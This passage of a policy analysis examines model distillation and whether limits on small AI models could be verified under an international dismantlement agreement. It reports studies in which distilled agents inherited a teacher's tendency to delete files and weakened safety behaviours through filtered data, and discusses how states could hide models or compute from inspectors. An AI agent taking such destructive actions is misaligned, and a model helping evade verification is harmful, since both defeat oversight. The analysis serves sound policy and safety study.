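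Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, and the student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 1, the loss is

−(0.9 × ln 0.6 + 0.08 × ln 0.3 + 0.02 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.60

The student's loss would fall to its minimum, about 0.38, if its predictions matched the teacher's exactly. Ordinary text would teach the student only that the answer is Canberra. The student also learns from the teacher that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne.

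This method requires the teacher's weights or a service that returns the full set of token probabilities. Commercial services usually return only text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens.

A developer can also have the teacher write answers and train the student to predict that text. This doesn't require the teacher's weights, so an outsider can do it through an ordinary paid account. A model's owner could do it from saved answers long after deleting the model.

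A student that only imitates its teacher gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Developers therefore also let the student attempt tasks and use the teacher's grades for reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that how capable the grader must be depends on the task. Almost anything can check a sum, but it takes a highly capable model to judge whether a student has converted an entire codebase into another programming language without breaking it. Written grades don't require access to the teacher's weights. In another version of this method, the teacher assigns a probability to each token the student wrote, which requires either the weights or a service that returns those probabilities.

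CNAS also counts it as distillation when the teacher cleans data by removing errors and poor material from text from other sources. When a teacher only grades or cleans, the student's training data need not include any of the teacher's answers. A clause that defined a student as a model trained on another model's answers would miss these cases.

### DeepSeek's six students

DeepSeek published six distilled models alongside R1 in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company made them by fine-tuning open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on 800,000 samples generated with R1. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt. AIME is a difficult American mathematics competition, MATH-500 has easier mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

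| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5B (Qwen) | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7B (Qwen) | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 8B (Llama) | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student, 14B (Qwen) | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 32B (Qwen) | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 70B (Llama) | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
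| 32B (Qwen), reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The 32-billion-parameter student has about a twentieth of R1's parameters and scored between 87% and 97% as high. It saves mostly memory rather than computation, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on the easier mathematics problems, but only 36% on AIME and 26% on programming.

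The last row shows the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model after DeepSeek gave it more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems, instead of training it on R1's answers. It scored lower than the distilled version on every test, by more than 25 points on AIME. DeepSeek concluded that a small model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning alone would need enormous computing power and might still not match a distilled one.

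Distillation itself took little compute. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that the dataset for R1's own fine-tuning had 6.4 billion tokens. If the students' samples came to about the same, training the 32-billion-parameter model on them once took about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly an eighth of the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. Stored as plain text, the samples would take up around 26 gigabytes, much less than the teacher's weights. If a clause required a party to delete a teacher but not its saved answers, the party would keep most of what it needs to make another student.

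These results are almost two years old, and R1 is now far behind the best models. DeepSeek only fine-tuned the students, although it expected that reinforcement learning afterwards could improve them substantially. Developers have since combined the two methods. In a February 2026 letter to a congressional committee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI wrote that Chinese developers had moved on from collecting a teacher's reasoning to "more sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" that also involve data cleaning and reinforcement learning. The scores in the table are therefore better read as a minimum for how much capability a student of that size can keep.

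But DeepSeek's comparison came from one laboratory and one way of doing reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning methods have improved too. DeepSeek also thought that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and larger reinforcement learning runs. So a government that kept only distilled models might keep much of its capability but advance more slowly than before.

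### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, made a broader study of when a teacher helps. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, using up to 512 billion tokens of English web text for a single model. The students learned from the teachers' full output probabilities. From the results, the researchers fitted a formula for the student's loss in predicting ordinary text, where a lower loss means a better model. In slightly simplified form it is:

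student's loss = teacher's loss + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the student's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it learns from. A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the experiments. A larger student or more text shrinks the part in brackets, which brings the student closer to its teacher. The factor g depends on how good the teacher is and how well the student would have done with ordinary training on the same amount of text. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%.

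As the teacher improves, its own loss falls but g rises, and eventually the rise in g can outweigh the fall in loss. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. Beyond some point, a better teacher produces a worse student because the student can no longer imitate it well. The strongest flagship is therefore not always the best teacher for a small model, and a scope clause that retires only the strongest models might leave older ones that can teach a small student nearly as well.

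They also found that ordinary training always catches up with distillation if the student gets enough text and computing power. Distillation is more efficient only when the student's training stays below a limit that rises with the student's size, and when the teacher already exists or has other uses. If a developer would have to train a teacher just to produce one student, training the student directly is more efficient.

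A dismantlement agreement would probably meet both conditions. The flagship models would be available until the parties retired them, and a limit on training compute would keep later training runs small. The tighter that limit, the more a government would gain from having distilled a student model, or saved a teacher's outputs, before the deadline.

But the study is narrower than that conclusion. Its largest model is smaller than three of DeepSeek's students, and it tests models on how well they predict web text. Two models with nearly the same loss can differ a lot at hacking if one was trained more on it, so nobody could use the formula to work out how large a student must be to break into a browser.

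### Distillation from a rival's models

In 2026 American developers disclosed that others had been distilling their models without permission, on a scale far beyond DeepSeek's 800,000 samples. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Lawfare, Anthropic later sent American lawmakers a letter attributing another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

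By September Anthropic had identified campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and over 23 million to Moonshot. The Alibaba period overlaps with the one in the earlier letter. Anthropic believes that Alibaba used its exchanges in training three recent generations of Qwen models. According to the report, SenseTime, another Chinese company, had bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors.

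Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS writes that each company's share would exceed R1's fine-tuning dataset by orders of magnitude. An equal split would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times the size of that dataset, which is a large difference but smaller than CNAS claims.

Chinese commentators reject the accusations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime. He called distillation a widely used technique and the allegations an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. Distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge that companies used fraudulent accounts. Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper's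 request for comment.

Anthropic has a commercial interest, and outsiders can't check most of its figures because they come from its own records, though the White House science office reached a similar conclusion in an April memorandum. Even if every figure is correct, a count of exchanges measures how much text a laboratory collected, not how much its models improved. CNAS points out that measuring the improvement directly would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do best on science and programming tests, which is consistent with heavy distillation but equally consistent with developers choosing to focus on economically useful skills.

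The disclosures raise the possibility that rivals negotiating a dismantlement agreement already hold models distilled from each other's. If an American flagship model were destroyed, a Chinese model could still have some of its capabilities, and the Chinese model's current owner might not know where all the training data came from. Secret government systems would be harder for a rival to distil. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. The main worry with a secret system is that its own government could distil it, because that government has the weights and can use every distillation method.

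### Small models on hacking and biology tests

Anthropic says that in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges collected to train it contained little about those subjects. Its explanation is that general reasoning improves performance on nearly every task. If this is right, it would matter a great deal for a scope clause, because a developer couldn't make distillation safe just by removing dangerous topics from the teacher's answers. The claim is plausible, but Anthropic published no data with it, so nobody else can tell how large the effect was or how small the student models were.

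The public tests mostly cover small models in general, however they were trained. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as possible by fine-tuning it for harmful tasks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the fine-tuning improved the model's performance, especially in biology, but that on average it still scored below o3, an earlier closed model from OpenAI. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger version did not reach the company's High level for either biological and chemical weapons or cybersecurity. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well.

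This negative result is stronger evidence than most, because OpenAI used its own advanced training tools and had reason to look for problems before a release it couldn't reverse. But it applies to one model in the summer of 2025, and the researchers warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. Anthropic's more recent Haiku 5.5 is above CB-1, the lower of the company's two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, but Anthropic doesn't publish the model's size, so this doesn't show how small a dangerous model could be.

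#### AISLE's tests after Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of the security company AISLE, tested how much of this work needed such a large model. He gave the code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised to cheaper models, most of them with published weights.

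Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models he tried found a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest, gpt-oss-20b, uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token. The models' results varied much more on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. The larger gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole problem in a single reply, while Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, called the code robust. On a third test, a short program that looks vulnerable but isn't, gpt-oss-20b gave the right answer and gpt-oss-120b did not. So a model's size was a poor predictor of whether it would succeed at a particular task.

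Critics objected that Fort had done the hardest part for the models. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the models received the relevant code and hints about what to look for, whereas Mythos had to search whole codebases. Fort himself had said that these were narrow tests and did not show that open models could find and exploit a flaw on their own. None of the models found the method Mythos had used to fit its FreeBSD attack into the available space. Several suggested alternatives, but nobody tested them.

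After a reader's challenge, Fort also showed six of the models a corrected version of the FreeBSD code, three times each. They had found the real flaw in all 18 runs on the old code, but they reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time. Commenters on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* saw the false reports as a sign that the models couldn't tell safe code from unsafe.

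False alarms become a serious problem in a search. If ten of a codebase's 10,000 functions have a real flaw, a model that finds all ten but raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest gives its user about 510 reports to check, about 500 of them wrong. The corrected FreeBSD function was probably harder to recognize as safe than ordinary code, so the models' error rate in a real search might be well below two-thirds, but even a low rate produces a lot of work. An intelligence agency could handle that work more easily than a lone criminal, especially if it could test the reports automatically.

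Fort replied to his critics that AISLE's complete system finds new flaws in heavily protected software. He claims in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the system matches Mythos at finding flaws, though not at writing exploits. The system uses a range of models and a good deal of human security expertise, so its success is weak evidence about what a small model can do alone. AISLE also sells the system, so it has an interest in showing that customers don't need Mythos.

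Specialised training may help small models more. According to AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*, IBM trained a family of security models with between 4 and 20 billion parameters. The largest ranked first at matching bug reports to the underlying type of weakness, and the smallest ranked second, both ahead of frontier models. This task is useful to defenders but very different from breaking into a network.

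AISLE did not test models distilled from Mythos, so its results can't show how much capability such a model would keep. The closest public case is Z.ai's exploit-building model, GLM-5.3. Anthropic reports that before the release, Z.ai's researchers had targeted the hacking abilities of leading American models, using one developer's best model to solve challenges and Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. The timing suggests that some of GLM-5.3's skill came from those models. But outsiders can't separate their contribution from Z.ai's own work, and both the test of GLM-5.3's exploits and the account of its training come from Anthropic. GLM-5.3 is also not a small model.

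### Which abilities survive

Student models most reliably keep the kind of reasoning shown in their training answers. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student solved almost 70% of the AIME problems, which often take thousands of tokens to work through. The answers to these problems are also short and checkable, so a developer can easily select good training examples.

Rare facts are probably harder to keep, since a model with fewer parameters has less room to store them. DeepSeek's results are consistent with this. The 7-billion-parameter student kept 95% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 69% of it on GPQA, where knowledge of science matters more. GPQA is multiple choice, and guessing would score about 25%, so the smallest student's raw score of 33.8% was only a little better than chance. But lost knowledge may not explain the lower GPQA scores, because the questions also need difficult reasoning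 and DeepSeek published no separate test of the students' memory for facts.

The post-training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 seems to have improved math much more than factual recall. On AIME 2024, a math competition, the V3 chat model scored 39.2% and R1 scored 79.8%. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, they scored 24.9% and 30.1%. If the teacher gained few facts from learning to reason, its reasoning examples are probably a poor way to pass facts to a student model.

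A government could make up for many of the facts a small model loses in distillation by giving it a search engine or a library of documents. This works badly for knowledge that nobody has written down, such as the tricks that make a difficult laboratory procedure work. A weaker memory may therefore limit a small model more in biological weapons work than in software, where the code is usually available to read.

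Long autonomous work is the other likely weakness, because small differences in reliability compound. If a task has 50 steps and a single error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 61% of such tasks, while one at 97% will finish about 22%. A student that seems nearly as good as its teacher on single questions could be much worse at an attack lasting many hours.

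There is little direct evidence on how much capability distilled small models keep on long tasks. DeepSeek's comparison of its distilled models includes no long task with tools, and AISLE used single questions and short follow-ups. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was further behind closed models on a simulated network attack than on short hacking tasks, which fits the expectation that the gap is larger on long tasks. But GLM-5.2 is a large model, and its lag may have other causes.

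Researchers have begun to distil agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes experiments with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The student models' abilities did not decline, but the students also acquired a teacher's tendency to take destructive actions, such as deleting files, even though the researchers had filtered the training data. The rate of unsafe behaviour rose by 34 percentage points in one setting and was 20 points above a comparison group in another. Results varied a lot between training runs.

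A student model can thus inherit bad behavior that nobody can see in its training data, and it may not inherit its teacher's safeguards. Anthropic says its own safeguards do not transfer. This makes sense for safeguards that run as separate programs and check each request, because they are not part of the answers the student learns from. Inspectors should not assume that a student is well behaved because its teacher is.

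The evidence that distilled small models keep reasoning ability in mathematics and programming is good, although most of the figures come from developers. The evidence that they lose facts and do worse on long-term work is mostly indirect. Even the dedicated studies are small. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), an October study of what students learn from written answers, used two families of open models and mostly a single training run for each experiment. It covers benchmark knowledge as well as hidden behaviours. Benchmark knowledge complicates every score in this area, because a student whose teacher has seen a test's questions may do well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

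### Finding a student's teacher

From a weights file, an inspector can learn a model's size and also which model the developer started from. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so the inspector can compare the file with a copy of the original. For DeepSeek's distilled models, this comparison would point to Qwen or Llama but would not reveal R1, because DeepSeek trained them on R1's answers without copying its weights.

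An inspector would have to look for signs of R1 in the student's behaviour instead. A student may share its teacher's style, make the same unusual mistakes, or even give its teacher's name when a user asks what it is. These signs are weak because text from popular models is common on the web, so an unrelated model may have learned the same traits by accident. Two developers who buy similar training data may also end up with similar models.

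Hidden traits might give better clues. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that a teacher can pass behavioural traits to a student through data unrelated to those traits, an effect they named subliminal learning (VentureBeat, *Subliminal learning*). *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) measures how much of a weakened safety behaviour passes to a student this way, and advises particular care when teacher and student share a base architecture. If the effect depends heavily on a shared architecture, hidden traits would be least useful as clues for a small student built on an unrelated model.

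These experiments also start with a known teacher and measure what reaches the student. An inspector would instead start with a suspect model and many possible teachers, some of which no longer exist. A method that works in the experiments may produce too many false matches in an inspection. Developers can also put a statistical pattern into a model's outputs and later look for it in other models, but a government distilling its own system would have no reason to help inspectors this way.

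Anthropic could make its accusations without solving this problem because the laboratories were using its service, which let it trace the campaigns through accounts, network data and the requests themselves. Under a dismantlement agreement, a government that distilled its own flagship model would hold the equivalent records, and inspectors would have to ask that government for them.

If the parties had kept sealed copies of the retired models, a close match in behaviour between a small model and one of those copies would justify asking for training records and interviewing the developers. With current methods, a match would rarely prove that the small model was distilled from the retired one, and the lack of a match would prove even less.

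## Whether limits on small models can be verified

Inspectors would have to find a small model before they could ask where it came from. A state might hide one it already had, which takes only a storage device and a modest computer. It might also train a new one after the agreement took effect. Training takes more hardware for longer, but the amount of hardware needed shrinks every year as training methods improve. The parties could set a limit low enough to cover small models, but they would have to know whether either side could detect a breach.

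### How quickly small models catch up

In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Prateek Puri of RAND measured how fast smaller models gain the abilities of larger ones. He collected scores for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Each score was a model's average on six tests, including mathematics, graduate-level science and following instructions. For each date, Puri took all the models that had passed a given score and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For a score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year. He found similar trends on the individual tests.

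The best model on the leaderboard scored 52%, so 35% was a middling result. The size needed to reach that score fell rapidly, but this does not mean that small models will soon match the best large ones. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models for these tests. The preprint dates from January 2026, but he last consulted many of its sources in May 2025, so the year he measured probably ended around then.

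### Campaigns that fit on ordinary hardware

Puri also estimated how much computing power a criminal or propagandist would need to repeat four kinds of campaign using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. One was an email fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti more than $46 million in 2015. Another was a network of 13,000 fake Twitter accounts that posted about 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum. The other two were blackmail with fake nude images and telephone fraud with cloned voices.

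He split each campaign into tasks such as writing an email or generating an image, and measured most of them on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. He then ran many simulations, varying the number and length of messages and the size of the model. To allow for anything he had left out, he widened the final range by a factor of ten at each end.

Ten V100s would be enough for any of the campaigns, even at the highest estimate, and Puri found that a buyer could get them second-hand for a few thousand dollars. At their rated 16-bit speeds, they have about as much capacity as 1.3 H100s, and the MIRI draft would let anyone keep 16 H100s undeclared.

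The fake accounts show how little computing some of this takes. At the top of Puri's basic assumptions, a model with 30 billion parameters writes 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each:

10^5 × 100 × 2 × (3 × 10^10) = 6 × 10^17 FLOP

A single H100 running at a tenth of its rated 16-bit speed could do this in less than two hours.

Puri argues that lowering the limit would disrupt legitimate users first. He reports that all five of the ordinary workloads he examined need more computing than any of the campaigns. For example, he estimates that predicting 559 protein structures takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP, and that training a system to recommend advertisements takes 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP.

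His own figures don't support this for every workload. He puts a day of transcription at a 20-seat call centre at no more than 10^14 FLOP, but even the smallest version of the fake-account campaign takes about 10^16. For a company's phishing filter, he assumes that 1,000 employees each receive 100 emails of 100 tokens, but mistakenly gives the total as 800,000 tokens instead of 10 million. With the correct total, the filter needs about as much computing as the smallest fake-account campaign.

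The figures support the weaker claim that harmful and legitimate uses overlap too much for any limit on computing to separate them. This is still a serious problem for a low limit, because a biology laboratory would register its computers and wait for permission, while a fraudster or a secret agency would not.

The campaigns Puri describes are also far from what rival powers fear most. Fraud and fake accounts do damage, but a government can already hire people to commit fraud and run fake accounts. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters could carry out the campaigns. The best evidence he cites is an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were as persuasive on political questions as many larger ones. He did not test whether a small model could break into a hardened system or help plan a war.

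### What inspectors can find

Scher and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 H100s would be easy to find and that one of 10,000 probably would be too. They consider it unclear how hard a cluster of 1,000 would be to find, and expect one of fewer than 100 to be difficult. These estimates are informed guesses, since nobody has tried to hide clusters of each size and sent inspectors to look for them.

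Large clusters are easy to find mostly because they use so much electricity. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and the transmission lines that carry that much power are visible in satellite images. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs only 0.7 megawatts, and sixteen chips need about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home electric car charger.

Scher and colleagues also rate search methods by cluster size. For one country checking another, they consider satellites very useful down to 10,000 chips, somewhat useful at 1,000 and no help at 100. They don't consider electricity monitoring useful below 10,000. To find a cluster of 100 chips, investigators would have to rely mainly on sales records, mandatory declarations, inspections, informants and information about the black market. Their timetable for registering clusters ends with single chips, which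 are marked "Never".

Sales records would miss many smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for 1,000 to 10,000 clusters of 100 chips each.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), but only about large-scale activity, which they define as the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. They describe six largely independent ways to check it: security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They conclude that states could eventually be confident in such checks, although engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the technology.

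They leave out small-scale use because checking it would mean intruding on small clusters and even consumer hardware, and would require more precise methods. Verification usually relies on samples and estimates, so a small violation can look like ordinary measurement error. For example, if power meters could measure the work done in a 100,000-chip data centre to within 1%, the operator could use 1,000 chips for something forbidden without the meters showing a clear discrepancy.

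Baker and colleagues doubt that a frontier model has to run at large scale to be dangerous, and they say small systems may often be enough for narrow military purposes. They expect most of their six methods to work poorly against a small project, since its computing could fall within the sensors' margin of error and only a few people would need to know about it. Chip security features and the devices that intercept data might still work. They could keep a model's weights encrypted so that only monitored chips could read them. This would help contain a model that the parties had agreed to keep, but not a copy that somebody had made earlier and was running on unmonitored chips.

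### When dangerous models fall below the floor

A limit on training compute works only while a dangerous model takes more computing than a cheat can hide. Suppose that training such a model takes C FLOP today, and that better methods divide this by g every year. Let V be the verification floor for training runs, also in FLOP. After t years, the model takes C ÷ g^t FLOP. It reaches the floor when this equals V, which gives

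t = ln(C ÷ V) ÷ ln(g)

Nobody knows the right value of C. The calculation below sets C at 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold for frontier models, but some dangerous models may need much less. The calculation sets V at 10^24 FLOP, which 100 H100s could complete in 117 days at the speed assumed in the MIRI draft.

The usual estimate of g comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. The paper fitted a formula relating a model's errors to its number of parameters and training tokens, and treated better methods as if they increased both numbers by a constant percentage each year. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so adding the two growth rates gives the rate for compute.

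"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people often round to 3, with an interval of about 1.8 to 6.3.

| Yearly factor g | Basis | Years until a 10^26 model needs only 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
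| 1.8 | Slow end of the interval | 7.8 |
| 3 | Central estimate, rounded | 4.2 |
| 6 | Near the fast end | 2.6 |
| 60 | Stress test | 1.1 |

A factor of 60 is far outside the interval, but the interval may not cover everything relevant. Ho and colleagues measured only the first large training run, not post-training, through which developers often distil small models. Puri's data include models improved in this way. The compute needed fell tenfold in a year, as size did, if the smaller models on his leaderboard had the same number of training tokens as the larger ones they caught up with, and a hundredfold if they had proportionally fewer. But developers often give small models extra tokens, in which case it fell less than tenfold. A factor of 60 therefore requires generous assumptions and is more useful for testing how bad things could get than as a forecast.

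The formula also assumes that progress is steady and helps models of all sizes equally. Ho and colleagues warn that some improvements help only large models, and that their results are not compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones. According to experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), better methods may have reduced the compute needed for training runs of about 10^16 FLOP by only a factor of 20 in total, less than the gain from better hardware. These experiments are a good reason not to extend the formula down to tiny models. But the runs were a hundred million times smaller than 10^24 FLOP, so they don't show that progress will slow before dangerous models reach the floor.

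Progress also comes in jumps. In the same experiments, 72% of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Another discovery of that size tomorrow would shorten the 4.2 years in the table to 2.4.

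Changing the floor changes the answer just as much. In the next table, C stays at 10^26 FLOP and a hidden cluster trains for a full year before anyone finds it.

| Largest cluster a state can hide (H100s) | FLOP in a year | Years at g = 3 | Years at g = 6 | Years at g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
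| 16 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

Scher and colleagues are unsure whether a state could hide a cluster of 1,000 chips. If it could, it would be able to train a dangerous model in secret after about a year of ordinary progress. If inspectors could find every cluster of more than 100 chips, it would take roughly three years of progress before secret training became possible.

Better chips shorten these times because a hidden cluster of the same size can do more. If chip speed doubled every two years, the first table's 4.2 years would fall to 3.2. The MIRI draft would ban research into faster AI chips partly for this reason.

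The formula also assumes that a state trains its model from scratch. A state that had kept a capable student model, or enough of a retired teacher model's outputs to train one, would not have to wait.

### Banning research that cuts compute needs

Scher and colleagues propose slowing the rate at which the compute needed to train a system of a given capability falls. They point out that if compute needs fall threefold each year, the size of the clusters that inspectors have to monitor must fall threefold too. After five years, a limit of 16 H100s would have to become less than a tenth of one H100, and some gaming cards are already more powerful than that. Their draft would therefore restrict research into training general-purpose systems with less compute and into spreading training over many small sites.

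In principle, a research ban would gain more time than better detection. If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of 3 a year, inspectors who learned to find training runs ten times smaller would gain 2.1 years. If a research ban cut that factor to 1.2, a model that now needs 100 times the compute of the smallest detectable run could be trained undetected after 25 years instead of 4.2.

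Whether states could enforce such a ban is much less certain. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that the group most critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies would notice a big secret project, but admit that an effort to develop a different kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

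A ban on research would probably work best against criminals and hobbyists, who depend on methods that others publish. A government with a secret laboratory could continue the research, and each discovery would be worth more because its rivals had stopped theirs. AI systems that could do some of the research would make such a laboratory smaller and harder to find.

The ban would also have to cover a lot of ordinary work. Ho and colleagues could not separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training data, so some of the progress they measured may come from choosing and cleaning text, which hospitals and translation companies also do. The MIRI draft exempts research on specific applications, but a better way to clean medical records could also help someone train a general model. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and defend it only as a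 necessity.

### Limiting the hardware that runs models

The parties could also rely on a hardware limit, which restricts how many copies of even a small model a state can run at once. Sixteen H100s running a model with 8 billion parameters at a tenth of their rated 16-bit speed could generate about 99,000 tokens per second, enough for roughly 2,000 copies writing 50 tokens per second each. The limit would therefore prevent a state from secretly putting millions of copies to work, but not thousands.

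Puri accepts that limits on computing at least stop mass surveillance and drone swarms from growing, because more computing directly increases the harm they do. But he points out that the fake accounts around the Brexit referendum needed very little computing, and that designing a dangerous pathogen with AI might not need much either.

A government also has many computers outside AI clusters. At 4 bits per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 4 gigabytes, so many office computers could run it, though slowly. An army with 100,000 desktops could put a copy on each. If the desktops were spread over hundreds of offices and each worked on its own task, they would arguably not count as a cluster under the MIRI draft.

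A rule strict enough to prevent this would have to cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues aren't sure anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try. A hardware limit between the two powers can therefore reduce how widely either state uses a hidden small model, but it can't prevent that use entirely.

### Inspections and informants

Under the MIRI draft, a party that suspects a violation can ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected country must open the site within 24 hours of the order. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left.

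These rules suit chips, which are bulky and hard to move unnoticed, but not small models. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight takes up 16 gigabytes, and its owner could send it elsewhere in about two minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Inspectors might still find logs or unexplained hardware, but they would probably arrive too late to find the model.

A more basic weakness in the draft's procedure is that the United States and China could each use their Executive Council veto to block inspections of their own sites. A veto would look suspicious, and a rival could treat it as grounds for leaving the agreement. But a government protecting a military secret would block an inspection whether or not it was cheating.

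Informants may be more useful because they can reveal a project that produces no visible signal. Scher and colleagues would forbid retaliation against them and offer them and their families asylum. How well this works depends heavily on how many people know the secret. If each of n people has an independent chance p of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

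If each person who knows about a project has a 1% chance of exposing it each year, a project known to 500 people has a 99% chance of exposure within a year. For a project known to ten people, the chance is only about 10% within a year and about 40% over five years. A government would choose the ten for their loyalty, so the true figures could be much lower. Baker and colleagues also think that methods based on personnel are unlikely to be reliable against small-scale use.

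A few engineers could keep a small model secret, but if an army used it every day, analysts and commanders would also have to know about it, or at least notice that their software had become surprisingly good. So informants are more likely to expose a model in wide use than one that a government saves for a single attack.

### Accepting what nobody can find

None of these measures would reliably detect a small model that a determined state keeps for occasional use. The parties could accept this gap if such a model were too weak to matter. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban accepted a similar gap for underground tests, although those tests mattered a great deal.

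Daley describes how American opponents of a complete nuclear test ban used a similar doubt. A country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but its usefulness to a cheat depended on the geology, the difficulty of digging the cavity, and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of the ban chose the assumptions most favourable to the cheat and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating was unacceptable. Opponents of a dismantlement agreement could argue the same way about small models, because somebody could always be hiding one. Daley thinks verification should aim to catch cheating with serious consequences early enough for the other side to respond.

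By that standard, two powers could safely ignore hidden models that can only do what Puri simulated. Either government could get much the same result from its own staff or a public model, and neither would gain a decisive advantage. But they could not safely ignore a small model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in hardened systems. One success might be enough for a decisive advantage, and the model could keep trying on unmonitored hardware.

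Better defences would make more of these hidden models tolerable. Puri recommends using AI to find and fix weaknesses, and making institutions harder to deceive. Defence is most promising for software, where an update that fixes a flaw stops every small model from exploiting it. Scher and colleagues, however, expect a period in which AI can attack critical systems before anyone has finished protecting them, and think some threats, possibly including biological weapons, may always favour the attacker.

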